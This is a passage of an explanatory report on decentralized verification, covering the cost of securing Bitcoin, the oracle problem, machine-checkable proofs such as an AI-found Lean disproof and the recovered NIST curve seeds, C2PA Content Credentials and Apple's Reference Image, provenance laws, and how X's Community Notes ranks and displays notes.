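Bitcoin counts computing work instead of identities, using a puzzle much like the one Douceur describes, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting into 1,000 accounts. But an attacker who does more work than all the honest participants combined can rewrite recent transaction history and, for example, spend the same coins twice. Budish calculates how much it costs to deter such an attack.

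Anyone may join in the work, known as mining, so miners keep joining until their combined costs equal their pay. If there are N units of computing power, each costing c per block of transactions, and the system pays p per block, then:

N × c = p

An attacker needs A times as much power as the honest miners, with A greater than 1, for a period of t blocks. To deter the attack, its cost must exceed V, the amount that the attacker could take:

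A × N × c × t > V

Replacing N × c with p gives the condition:

p > V / (A × t)

In Budish's main example, the cheapest attack uses 1.43 times the honest miners' power for about 14 blocks, which costs about as much as honestly mining 20 blocks. To deter it, the system must pay miners 5% of the amount an attacker could steal for every block. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so protecting it against a $1 billion theft would cost $7.2 billion a day, or $2.6 trillion a year. This cost rises in proportion to the size of the possible theft.

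Budish compares Bitcoin to a bank whose only protection is a huge number of guards. A real bank needs only a few guards because robbers also have to worry about the police and prison, and one police force protects thousands of banks. A brand is also cheaper to maintain than Bitcoin's security, because customers' trust doesn't depend only on the last day of advertising.

Budish reports that miners have earned about $250,000 per block in recent years. By the same rule, that should deter only thefts of less than $5 million, yet nobody has successfully attacked Bitcoin in this way, probably because an attacker would lose more than the running cost. Miners use specialized machines that would become worthless if an attack destroyed confidence in the currency. Budish estimates that this could make an attack 1,000 to 10,000 times more expensive. However, the possibility of such a collapse also makes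 the currency an attractive target for saboteurs.

Since 2022, Ethereum has used another deterrent, requiring participants to lock up coins that the system can confiscate if they cheat. Budish and two colleagues have shown that this deterrent can work only if the network is reliable and the attacker holds less than two thirds of the locked coins. Against a larger attacker, the system would need outside help, such as the law.

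The limit applies to ledgers that anonymous strangers maintain without legal protection. Many verification systems need only a record that nobody can secretly change. Known organizations can provide that cheaply by chaining entries with hashes, a method that Budish traces to 1991, long before Bitcoin. The public certificate logs described earlier use hashes for a similar purpose.

*Money, Blockchains, and Social Scalability* argues that public blockchains are worth using even though they are very inefficient, because they let people cooperate who share no laws, customs or language. Unlike residents of the same city, a journalist in exile and a source at home may have no court that both could use.

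### The oracle problem

Suppose a contract on a blockchain will pay a whistleblower $1 million if the mayor took a bribe. The blockchain can verify that the whistleblower signed the claim and that the money is there, but not whether the mayor took the bribe. Somebody has to enter that information from outside, a source programmers call an oracle, and the blockchain will preserve the entry unchanged even if it's false.

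A newspaper could be the oracle, but then the newspaper decides who gets paid and the blockchain only carries out the decision. A vote among accounts would be open to Sybil attacks. Voters could instead put up money and lose it if they disagree with the majority. But if honest voters had put up $100,000 in total, anyone with slightly more could outvote them and collect the $1 million. This resembles Budish's condition, because the money at risk has to grow with the value of a successful lie.

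The oracle problem affects every database, including a court's. A court can at least call witnesses and jail people for perjury.

### Claims that carry their own proof

The case for decentralized verification is strongest for claims that anyone can check without trusting whoever made them. Mathematics has the clearest examples. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is about polyhedra, which are shapes with flat faces, such as cubes, in any number of dimensions. According to the conjecture, one can get from any corner to any other by following a number of edges that is at most some polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions, which rules out exponential growth. The mathematician Gil Kalai ran an online collaboration in 2010 to try to settle it. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, describes the disproof that OpenAI released on November 24, 2026,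 one of many recent results from AI.

Nobody could check this disproof by drawing the shapes. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts reports, based on an AI system's output, that the smallest shape has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions. But the disproof is written in a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify step by step. Huiberts, who works on these problems, had "not looked at the proof" and believed it because of the Lean certificate.

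A proof like this would be just as good if it came from a known liar. The reader still has to trust Lean and trust that the formal statement means what people think it means. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that people have to check the statement's meaning. Anyone with the skills can do this, though, and nobody can stop them. Experts are still needed, since knowing that a proof is correct is different from understanding it. Kalai reports, for example, that a colleague is planning an online seminar on the new results.

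A case from cryptography is closer to a public controversy, because it began with distrust of an authority. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, which much of the internet now uses for encryption and signatures. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the starting numbers, or seeds, without saying where they came from, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the fear was reasonable, because the NSA did put a backdoor into a different standard.

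Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that the company's AI model traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator that the NSA had started with the time on the clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, checked this by writing a separate program. The seed for the curve called P-256 is the 1,842nd candidate the generator produces when started with 871696354, the computer timestamp for 1:52:34 a.m. universal time on August 16, 1997.

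Anyone can repeat this without trusting the NSA, Anthropic or Valsorda. The result also corrected the best previous account, based on people's memories of an NSA employee, that the seeds were hashes of a joking sentence.

The answer leaves the NSA little room for cheating. Valsorda supposes that the NSA could have chosen any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable seeds that followed. That makes about 63 million × 16, or a billion options (2³⁰). The best-known theory of how the NSA could have hidden a weakness requires about 2⁷⁰ options, a trillion times as many. About half of the seeds that seem valid never appeared in the standard, which remains unexplained, but the 16 candidates generously allow for that.

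This check increased confidence in a central authority's work. Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over a popular rival design. In *A Good Day for Cryptography*, Robinson (2026) welcomes the answer on behalf of the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority. The nonprofit received the $36,864 prize. The gain in trust was probably modest, though, since Valsorda and Anthropic both say most specialists already trusted the curves.

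### How many public disputes are like this?

For both the disproof and the seeds, all the necessary information is public, everyone accepts the same rules for checking it, and checking is far easier than finding the answer was. A few public disputes share these features, such as whether a city's published spending adds up to the stated total, whether a study's conclusions follow from its published data, or whether two copies of a document are identical.

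Most disputes can't be settled by rerunning a computation. Political arguments are usually about what somebody did, meant or caused, which a program can't reproduce the way it can regenerate a seed from 1997.

Even a dispute that looks mathematical often depends on an earlier fact. Residents can add up published vote totals themselves, but correct addition doesn't show that the ballots were genuine, so someone must also have watched the ballot boxes. Self-proving claims can still narrow such disputes. If a program settles the addition, the two sides only have to agree on who should watch the boxes.

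### When each form has the advantage

Verification tends to centralize when each check takes a lot of money or effort, when people need one binding answer, or when someone must be able to punish liars. All three apply to criminal trials and land ownership. Small groups can verify claims without a central authority if their members know one another and expect to meet again.

Federated verification is the better choice when an authority is somewhat discredited but has rivals. In the example with 50 sources, one certifier costs each reader $1.10, five cost $5.50, and checking everything alone costs $100. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the single certifier is corrupt, and that comparing five would expose this. Paying for five is worthwhile if being misled would cost the reader more than $44. If there are no rivals, the reader would have to check everything alone, which is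 worthwhile only if being misled would cost more than $989. Customers of a discredited authority are therefore more likely to switch to another authority than to all start checking for themselves.

Fully decentralized verification becomes more attractive when each side of a dispute rejects every authority the other would accept. It works best if the claim can carry its own proof, as the seeds did. Otherwise the two sides still need an oracle, and they may not agree on one.

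AI could change these calculations by making it cheaper for individuals to check sources. If vetting a source costs 2 cents instead of $2, then 1,000 readers can each vet all 50 sources for a total of $1,000. The certifier would spend only $1 on vetting but still $1 on serving each reader, for a total of $1,001. It would therefore lose its cost advantage, unless AI also made serving readers cheaper.

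AI lowers the cost of checking some claims much more than others. It can compare documents, test calculations and look for contradictions at almost no cost. But somebody still has to visit a restaurant to find a waiter, and organizations with many readers will still be better able to pay for that. Verification also spreads out only if readers' checks are independent. If 1,000 readers all use the same model, they will share its mistakes, and the company that runs it will have as much influence over them as a single certifier would.

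## Can signed records of origin work without a central authority?

Suppose the city newspaper sends a photographer to the restaurant to photograph the mayor and the developer shaking hands at the door. The newspaper wants readers to be able to confirm that a camera took the picture and that nobody has secretly altered it since. The leading system for this is Content Credentials, which are signed provenance records defined by the C2PA standard. Anyone may use the standard, whose backers include Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC, Google and Sony.

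### One photograph, from the lens to the reader

When the photographer takes a picture, the camera computes a hash of it and puts the hash in a manifest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. This manifest might also include the camera's model and the time. The camera signs the manifest with its private key and attaches it to the file.

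At the newspaper, an editor crops the picture, brightens the faces and adds a caption. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* points out that even honest edits like these change the file's hash, or digital fingerprint, so it no longer matches the camera's. The editing software adds a second manifest with the new hash, a list of the changes and a link to the camera's manifest, and signs it with a different key. Readers now depend on both the camera maker and the software company.

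A resident can run the published picture through a checking program. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report from Microsoft, divide the check into three steps:

1. Find a signed manifest in the file.
2. Test the signature, and look for the signer's certificate on a trust list.
3. Compute the picture's hash and compare it with the one in the manifest.

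If all three succeed, the resident has the same file that the newspaper's software signed, and nobody has changed the statements in the manifest. Whether those statements are true depends on the signer. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* notes that the record also can't cover anything that nobody recorded, so it might not show whether the mayor shook hands with forty people that evening. A forger could also point a signing camera at a high-quality screen showing a fake, and the camera would produce a valid record for the resulting photograph.

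If the file has no manifest, the resident learns almost nothing, because most genuine pictures don't have one either.

### Reconnecting a lost record

Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes remove a picture's manifest, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. A watermark can last longer because it is in the picture itself. Software makes tiny changes to the pixels that people can't see but a decoder can read as an identification number. The number points to a copy of the manifest in a database called a manifest store. *Content Credentials*, guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, describes adding both a watermark and a fingerprint. The fingerprint is a "soft" hash that stays much the same after small edits, so it can be used to find similar pictures in a database.

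The resident still has to compare the recovered manifest with the picture. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in all of those the picture's hash matched the hash in a valid manifest. If a platform has shrunk the picture to save space, the hashes won't match. The resident can find out that the newspaper signed a similar picture and compare the two by eye, but no longer has a mathematical guarantee that the picture is unaltered. So a watermark fully restores a record only if the platform deleted the manifest and left the rest of the file unchanged.

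Watermarks and manifests can also contradict each other. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) showed that an image can have a valid manifest claiming human authorship and a watermark identifying it as AI-generated. The image passes both checks because neither check uses the other's result. A program that compared the results would catch the contradiction.

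Somebody also has to run the decoder and the manifest store. If everyone can use the decoder, an attacker can keep altering a picture until the decoder no longer detects the watermark. Young and colleagues therefore want extra safeguards before companies open their decoders to the public. Restricting access to platforms and selected journalists would be safer, but then ordinary residents couldn't check pictures for themselves.

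### Who keeps the list?

The second step of the check depends on a trust list, which plays the same role as the browsers' lists of certificate authorities. C2PA launched a Conformance Program in 2025 that approves cameras, software, checking programs and the authorities that issue certificates. According to Young and colleagues, it also updates the official list and governs how authorities issue and revoke certificates. A camera maker that C2PA turns away can still sign pictures, but programs that use the official list will not recognize the signatures.

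The specification is open, so anyone can write a checking program that uses a list other than this one. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a tally of signed images by the standards body for news media, relies on IPTC's own list and warns that some legitimate signers may be missing from it. Two programs that both work correctly can therefore give different results for the same file. Content Credentials are federated by the definition used here, since many companies issue records under shared rules, but one coalition maintains the most important list.

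In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its signing service after a photographer found a way to make a Z6 III camera sign a picture it had not taken. Such a revocation protects readers only if the programs that check signatures respond to it.

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that some approved checking programs accepted manifests signed with certificates that were known to be compromised. Different programs also gave inconsistent results, and attackers could change parts of a file that the hash did not cover. The Conformance Program, which is supposed to prevent such problems, was certifying products without a technical review.

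These findings concern version 2.2 of the specification and an early version of the program. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 and Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone adopted some of their suggestions. Young and colleagues say that with version 2.3, the program began to define and enforce security levels for certificates. Checking software could use these levels to treat a well-protected camera differently from an app whose key is easy to steal, but a central company would still have to assess the camera honestly.

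### Apple's single signature

In September 2026 Apple introduced a rival design, Reference Image, on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple (2026) objects that C2PA-based systems attach provenance only after capture, allow a compromise anywhere in the chain of edits to go unnoticed, and can link a picture to a particular device or person.

In Apple's system, the sensor signs the raw pixels before they reach the phone's software. Two time tokens from Apple show the earliest and latest times the photographer could have taken the picture. This produces a "digital negative" that nobody can view yet. If the photographer wants to publish it, the phone sends it to Apple's servers, which check the sensor's signature, do the minimum processing needed and sign the result. The photographer can freely edit the ordinary version of the photo, while this signed reference version still shows what the sensor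 captured.

All reference images carry the same Apple signature, so an outsider can't tell whether two of them came from the same phone. This protects a photographer in a dictatorship better than a certificate for each camera would, but the protection depends on one company signing for everybody. If a hundred companies each signed their own customers' pictures, the signature on a picture would narrow down who took it. Decentralizing the signers can therefore reduce photographers' anonymity.

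Apple controls nearly everything in return. It certifies the sensors, signs the pictures, and can revoke every image from a sensor with suspicious output. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, praises the design but notes that one of the fraud checks is an AI model whose workings Apple keeps secret. Secrecy makes the model harder to fool, but a photographer whose pictures it wrongly rejects may have trouble proving the mistake. Gregory adds that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the check detects photographs of screens. Developers raised the same problem in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), and noted that the promised anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

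### How records disappear on the way to readers

Consumer cameras have supported Content Credentials since October 2023, when Leica released the M11-P. Sony and Fujifilm first added support in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*. Canon's EOS R1, Nikon's Z6 III and Google's Pixel 10 have since added it, and Sony released the first camcorder with it in 2025. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, from early 2025, attached a record only to pictures edited with AI. PetaPixel called this backward because proving that a photo is genuine is much easier than proving that one is fake.

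PetaPixel also found that camera makers and publishers were each waiting for the other to adopt the system first. Newsrooms have since found that buying new cameras is easier than adapting their other equipment and software. Kodera's account of a provenance conference in Tokyo in October, *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (小寺, 2026), reports that Adobe Premiere can handle the records but specialized news editing programs cannot. Broadcasters would also need to upgrade their archives, video servers and encoders. Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* reports that participants at a June 2026 workshop also found the standard hard to implement because it affects every step of the work.

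An example with invented rates shows why partial adoption achieves so little:

| Stage | Share that gets through | Photos left out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The camera signs the photo | 40% | 4,000 |
| The record survives editing | 50% | 2,000 |
| The platform keeps the record | 30% | 600 |
| The reader looks at it | 20% | 120 |

Readers see the record for only 1.2% of the photos. If every camera signed every picture, that share would rise only to 3%. Platforms could do more, since keeping every record would raise it to 4%, and showing the records prominently might lead more readers to look at them.

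The real losses appear to be larger than in the invented example, where 6% of photos still have a record after the third stage. By July 1, 2026, IPTC had analyzed 6,845 images from news websites around the world and found manifests on 15 of them, or 0.22%. The share had risen from 0.09% in mid-May, but that was an increase from four images to 15, and four of the 15 came from IPTC's own website.

OpenAI, an AI company, had signed six of the 15 images, more than any other signer. IPTC had signed four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker was among these signers, although a picture signed by Adobe's software may also contain an earlier record from a camera. Of the 15 records, 13 were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its picture, which typically happens when the service that delivers a website's images compresses them again.

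Social platforms have done better at reading records than at showing them. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labeled 169, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own AI tools. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, responded that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally, and that he expected more platforms to display them soon.

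By March 2026 the platforms had improved. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything made with OpenAI's models in Indicator's second test, according to a summary by IPTC. The remaining failures were partly due to incompatible formats. Meta marked its AI images with an older kind of metadata that LinkedIn didn't read. Google and OpenAI used different versions of C2PA, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. An open standard lets companies make such choices independently, which in this case left gaps in labeling that a single owner could have closed.

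These tests used AI-generated posts, so they don't show how often a platform would keep the record on a genuine photograph of the mayor. A June 2026 test provides some more direct evidence. Only three of nine major platforms accepted signed files automatically, according to Rubin Lake's *Digital Provenance*, a consultancy's assessment of the technology.

### Do labels help readers?

Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, tested how people respond when they do see a record. They showed previews of six news articles with pictures to 6,114 people, who reflected the audiences of six news sources in the United States, Britain and Norway. Some saw a provenance label, in one of three levels of detail, and others saw none. The labels made pictures seem more transparent and credible and raised trust in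 the news source.

This is encouraging for newspapers, but readers who feel more trust don't necessarily judge better. Suppose the newspaper publishes the signed handshake picture under the headline "Mayor seals secret deal", when the two had met by chance. Every statement in the manifest is still true. If labels make any picture more credible, a label would make this one mislead more people. An experiment could test this by pairing genuine signed pictures with false captions and measuring whether people believe the captions. A useful label would raise belief in true stories without raising belief in the false captions.

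Accurate labels can also discredit genuine pictures. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph, such as erasing a speck of dust, and posts the result. The record correctly lists an AI edit, but a platform that reduces it to "made or edited with AI" would help anyone who wants to dismiss the whole picture. Showing the original beside the edited version, with the changed area marked, would defeat the attack, but only among readers who look at the comparison.

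Widespread labeling would also change what it means for a picture to have no label. Suppose a resident thinks that an unfamiliar photo has a 50% chance of being genuine. If 0.2% of genuine photos and no fakes carry a record, the absence of one leaves the chance at about 50%. If 90% of genuine photos carried one, its absence would lower the chance to 9%:

0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.09

If people came to distrust unsigned pictures, as advocates such as PetaPixel hope, a witness with an old phone would have much more trouble convincing anyone. Young and colleagues worry about people who record human rights abuses without access to signing tools. Viewers would have learned to ignore their pictures, even though the pictures would be no worse as evidence than they are today.

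### Privacy and overpromising

WITNESS, a human rights group that Gregory directs, has campaigned for trustworthy cameras for more than a decade and helped C2PA study possible harms. It is also one of the system's most detailed critics on privacy. Masnick (2026) quotes a hypothetical case from its report, in which a documentary filmmaker's editing software attaches her name to every file by default. She films a confrontation between managers and workers and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but her name goes with it because she has never opened the advanced settings.

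Removing a photographer's name from published records wouldn't always protect their privacy. WITNESS warns that somebody who collects the records could combine times, places and device numbers to track the photographer's movements. Checking a record can also reveal what a viewer has been looking at. A government could require journalists to register their identity before they can attach valid credentials, without changing the standard. A system with many independent signers can still serve a central authority if that authority decides who may publish.

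The standard's supporters can reply that names are optional. Young and colleagues treat privacy as essential and see value in identity only when a person or organization deliberately includes it. That answers the objection to the standard's rules, but the filmmaker would still need software with better defaults, because hers made the choice for her.

Rubin Lake cites a June 2025 commentary from the policy research organization RAND, *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, as a warning against promising more security than these systems can deliver. Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded C2PA, make a similar point about cameras, arguing that no ordinary offline device can give high-confidence results because its owner can tamper with it and steal its key. Manufacturers would have to build in protected hardware, as Apple has done. Records that a company creates and signs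 in its own data center are more secure, but their security depends partly on trusting the people who run it.

Supporters mostly accept that the technology has limits. In *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, Ibrahim (2026), an executive at the authentication company Truepic, concedes that it is "not a silver bullet" but argues that AI systems should not base important decisions on unverified pictures. His examples range from car insurance claims to drone strikes. The two sides disagree mainly about timing. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA does not yet offer the guarantees needed for reliable use, while Ibrahim wants consequential decisions to depend on authentication.

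They could both be right about different settings. An insurer can tell customers to photograph a dented car with a particular app that sends the picture straight to the insurer. The losses in the table then mostly disappear, because no newspaper edits the picture, no platform strips the record, and the insurer always looks at it. This verification is also highly centralized, because the insurer chooses the app and decides whether to believe the result.

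### What a blockchain adds

A hash on a blockchain can show that a picture existed by a certain date without relying on a camera maker or a trust list. Shapiro, Alpturer and colleagues (2024) point out in *I Wasn’t There* that the owner can keep the picture secret in the meantime, because the hash reveals nothing about it.

The waiter who filmed the envelope could register the video's hash that night and release the video a month later, after the mayor has announced a run for governor. The mayor couldn't then claim that opponents forged the video in response to the announcement, but could still claim that they forged it earlier, because the hash sets only the latest possible date. To set an earliest date as well, the phone would have to sign the video together with something nobody could have predicted, such as the hash of the newest block. Apple's time tokens set both dates, but Apple issues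 them, so they rely on a central authority.

OpenTimestamps, a service that began in 2016, offers this kind of dating for free. It combines many users' hashes into one, as certificate logs do, and records the combined hash on the Bitcoin blockchain. Each user gets a small proof file that links their original hash to the recorded one. Anyone with a copy of Bitcoin's history can check the proof, even if the service shuts down. This comes closer to decentralized verification than anything else in this section. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the software that creates C2PA records and the software that checks them can differ on a signature's time, so an independent public timestamp could strengthen Content Credentials as well as compete with them.

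But it provides only a date. It doesn't identify the photographer or show what happened in the restaurant (the oracle problem). Shapiro and colleagues considered paying participants to hire forensic experts and then vote on whether a video is real, but noticed that participants could keep the money and vote at random.

Well-known institutions ran the best-documented trials. The University of Surrey's *How to know where things come from* describes ARCHANGEL, in which national archives from Britain, Estonia, Norway, Australia and the United States tested a shared blockchain for records of digital files. John Collomosse, who led the project, presented it as a shift from trust in institutions to trust in technology. But the archives maintained the ledger, so the public still had to trust them to enter the right files. Sharing the ledger did make it hard for one archive to rewrite its records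 secretly, since the others would notice.

The researchers later extended the idea to news with a browser extension that looked for records about photographs online. In 2019, The New York Times also worked with IBM to build a prototype that stored information about news photos on a blockchain. The prototype never became a regular service, and the newspaper joined Adobe in starting the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes what became Content Credentials. Starling Lab worked with Canon and Reuters on a prototype for authenticating photojournalism. Ibrahim made a similar shift. He recommended blockchain evidence against Syria's president in a 2018 newspaper article and defended the C2PA approach in 2026.

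These examples suggest that publishers cared more about compatibility with cameras and editing software than about removing the last trusted party. Human rights work is a stronger case for public ledgers, because the evidence may have to outlast the organization that collected it. Poynter's *The real threat of AI is the collapse of trust* describes early efforts to authenticate evidence of war crimes with hashes and to secure the testimonies of 60,000 genocide survivors.

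| System | Who issues? | Who revokes? | Who settles disputes? | Can users leave with their records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials | Approved companies with certificates from approved authorities | The authority, or C2PA by changing its list | C2PA for the list, each platform for what it displays | Yes, but other checkers may not accept the signer |
| Apple Reference Image | Apple | Apple | Apple | Partly: users keep the picture, but only Apple can vouch for it |
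| Watermark and manifest store | The company that adds the watermark | Whoever runs the store | Whoever runs the decoder | No, the number is useless without the store |
| Shared ledger of archives | Member archives | Members, by adding a correction | Members | Partly: other members hold copies |
| Public timestamp | Anyone | Nobody | Nobody; anyone can recompute the proof | Yes |

### What the law requires

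Lawmakers are now pushing for provenance harder than readers are. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can detect it. A code of practice sets out ways to comply. Companies that don't comply with Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Masnick reports that the rules led Anthropic to watermark AI-generated text, and objects that a simple "AI" mark doesn't distinguish a non-native speaker who wanted help with English from someone trying to deceive.

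The European rule requires synthetic content to be marked, so it would not directly help verify the handshake photograph, which AI did not make. A forger can avoid the marks by using a model that doesn't add them, so an unmarked picture could still be fake.

California's AI Transparency Act goes further, in three stages that Young and colleagues describe:

| From | Who must act | What they must do |
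|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Large providers of generative AI | Put hidden provenance data in AI images, video and audio, offer a visible label, and provide a free detection tool |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data that follows a recognized standard, keep it where technically feasible, and show it to users |
| January 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Give users the option to include provenance data |

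The 2027 rule targets platforms, which in the invented example lost 70% of the records that reached them. If the rule raised the share of records that platforms keep from 30% to 90%, readers would see the record for 3.6% of photos instead of 1.2%, even if nothing else changed. The 2028 rule would probably do less, because photographers can leave the option off.

Katz (2026), in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label*, calls such laws the best chance to tell what is real, though Katz works for Encypher, which sells provenance technology. Young and colleagues are more cautious. The California law asks for hidden marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where feasible, but they note that skilled attackers can remove even the best watermarks. They also fear that platforms will comply by displaying ordinary unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit. A forger could then give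 an old picture a new date, and the platform would present that date as provenance.

China gives the state a more direct role. Its rules on "deep synthesis" already required providers to label AI content that might mislead the public and banned anyone from removing the labels. More detailed measures, which took effect on September 1, 2025, require both visible labels and hidden metadata, and make platforms check uploads for the metadata. If a platform finds none but detects signs of AI, it must label the post as suspected AI content. Users can't choose a different trust list, because the government sets the rules and the platforms apply them.

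All three laws make companies provide records whether or not the public has lost trust, so a rise in signed or labeled media after 2026 will be poor evidence that doubt drove people to seek verification. The laws also favor standards that regulators already recognize. California's platform rule covers formats from an "established standards-setting body," which suits C2PA. A camera collective with its own trust list could still publish signed pictures, but the law wouldn't require platforms to show readers its records unless it followed such a standard.

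## Can crowds and markets decide what is true?

A signed record can show that a camera took a picture of the mayor, but someone still has to judge what the picture means. X leaves this to volunteers, who write and rate short corrections called Community Notes. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, have to settle questions of fact before they can pay the winners. Supporters see both as ways to establish facts without an editor or a judge.

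### How a note reaches a post

X launched Community Notes in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) counts 930,000 users who had written or rated at least one note. A note goes through four steps:

1. A contributor writes a short note on a post, says whether the post is misleading, and links to a source.
2. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0.
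3. An algorithm uses everyone's ratings to estimate how helpful the note is to people with different viewpoints.
4. X displays the note under the post if the estimate reaches 0.40 and the note passes some further tests. The decision can change for two weeks, and then it becomes permanent.

The third step uses a bridging algorithm, a ranking rule that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give its central equation:

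predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + rater viewpoint × note viewpoint

The algorithm searches for the values that best predict all the ratings people have given. It infers viewpoints from those ratings, without data on which party a rater supports, and people who tend to like the same notes get similar values. In practice, raters with negative values lean left and those with positive values lean right.

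Suppose that 800 raters lean one way and 200 the other. Note A gets a helpful rating from 95% of the larger group and 15% of the smaller one. Note B gets one from 70% of each. In a simple count, note A wins:

Note A: (0.95 × 800 + 0.15 × 200) / 1,000 = 79%

Note B: (0.70 × 800 + 0.70 × 200) / 1,000 = 70%

To apply the bridging equation, give the larger group a viewpoint of +1 and the smaller group −1, and suppose that the overall mean and leniency add up to 0.25 for everyone. For note A:

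0.95 = 0.25 + helpfulness + viewpoint

0.15 = 0.25 + helpfulness − viewpoint

Note A has a helpfulness score of 0.30 and a viewpoint score of 0.40. Note B scores 0.45 for helpfulness and zero for viewpoint, so it is the only one to reach the helpfulness threshold of 0.40. The group of 800 can't outvote the group of 200, because the equation counts one-sided support toward a note's viewpoint score instead of its helpfulness score. The result would be the same if the groups were equal in size.

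*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes another hurdle for real notes. To avoid displaying notes because of a few lucky ratings, the algorithm in effect starts each note with about nine ratings of zero. If k people have rated a note, its helpfulness is multiplied by k / (k + 9). Note B would therefore need 72 ratings to reach 0.40, and even a note that every rater found helpful would need 11.

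### What notes achieve

Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X, summarize the evidence in its favor in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). In a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, 97% were entirely accurate. One estimate is that reposts fall by 46% once a note appears, and another is that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62%. Users are also more likely to delete a post of theirs that gets a note. People trust a note that explains what is wrong more than a generic warning label.

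The accuracy figure is for a subject with good medical sources, so it may be too high for notes about politics or war. But in *The trust-consensus paradox*, an independent report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) also find that users across the political spectrum appear to trust notes, including some users whom notes have corrected.

Most Community Notes never appear on X. An analysis of all 1.76 million notes from January 2021 to March 2025 found that the share of English notes X displayed fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025 (Chopra, 2025, *More than 90% of X’s Community Notes are never published*). The main problem is a shortage of ratings. In October 2026, 88% of all notes were still waiting for more ratings, a share that had barely changed in three years (DiResta, 2026, *Briefing*).

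Notes have done particularly badly in emergencies. De la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which hit the United States in autumn 2024. The posts had more than 111 million views in total, but only five of them (10%) got a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. That figure is rough because it comes from so few notes, and the report elsewhere gives it as a median. Over a full year, the median delay for displayed notes was 15.6 hours.

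Disagreement also keeps accurate notes hidden. ISD's analysts reviewed the 25 proposed notes about the 2024 US election with the most ratings. They judged 11 accurate, necessary and up to X's standards, but X had displayed only two. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a similar failure in 2026, when influencers claimed that officials had rigged the count against Los Angeles mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press and law enforcement disputed the claim, and people and AI systems proposed notes, but none got enough support from both sides.

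Before the November 2026 midterms, NewsGuard identified posts on X with false election claims and found Community Notes on only 13 of them. The other 93.1% had none, according to EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026).

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much notes reduce the total spread of false posts. Laprevotte reports that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. Suppose that a note cuts the remaining reposts by 46%, and that one false post in ten gets a note:

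0.46 × 0.20 × 0.10 ≈ 0.9%

Even if notes work well on the posts that get them, they might prevent less than 1% of all reposts of false claims. The true figure could be higher if notes also discourage people from posting false claims.

Community Notes also cannot reassure people about a true post. Contributors can write a note saying that a post is accurate, but X's rules prevent it from appearing. If the mayor's video were genuine and half the city doubted it, a volunteer could not put a confirmation under it. Wack and Warren found 2,981 notes calling a post accurate on posts that users had asked Grok to check. Of the 29,294 questioned posts they analyzed, 84.4% had no note of any kind, and only 3.3% displayed one.

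### When the crowd became software

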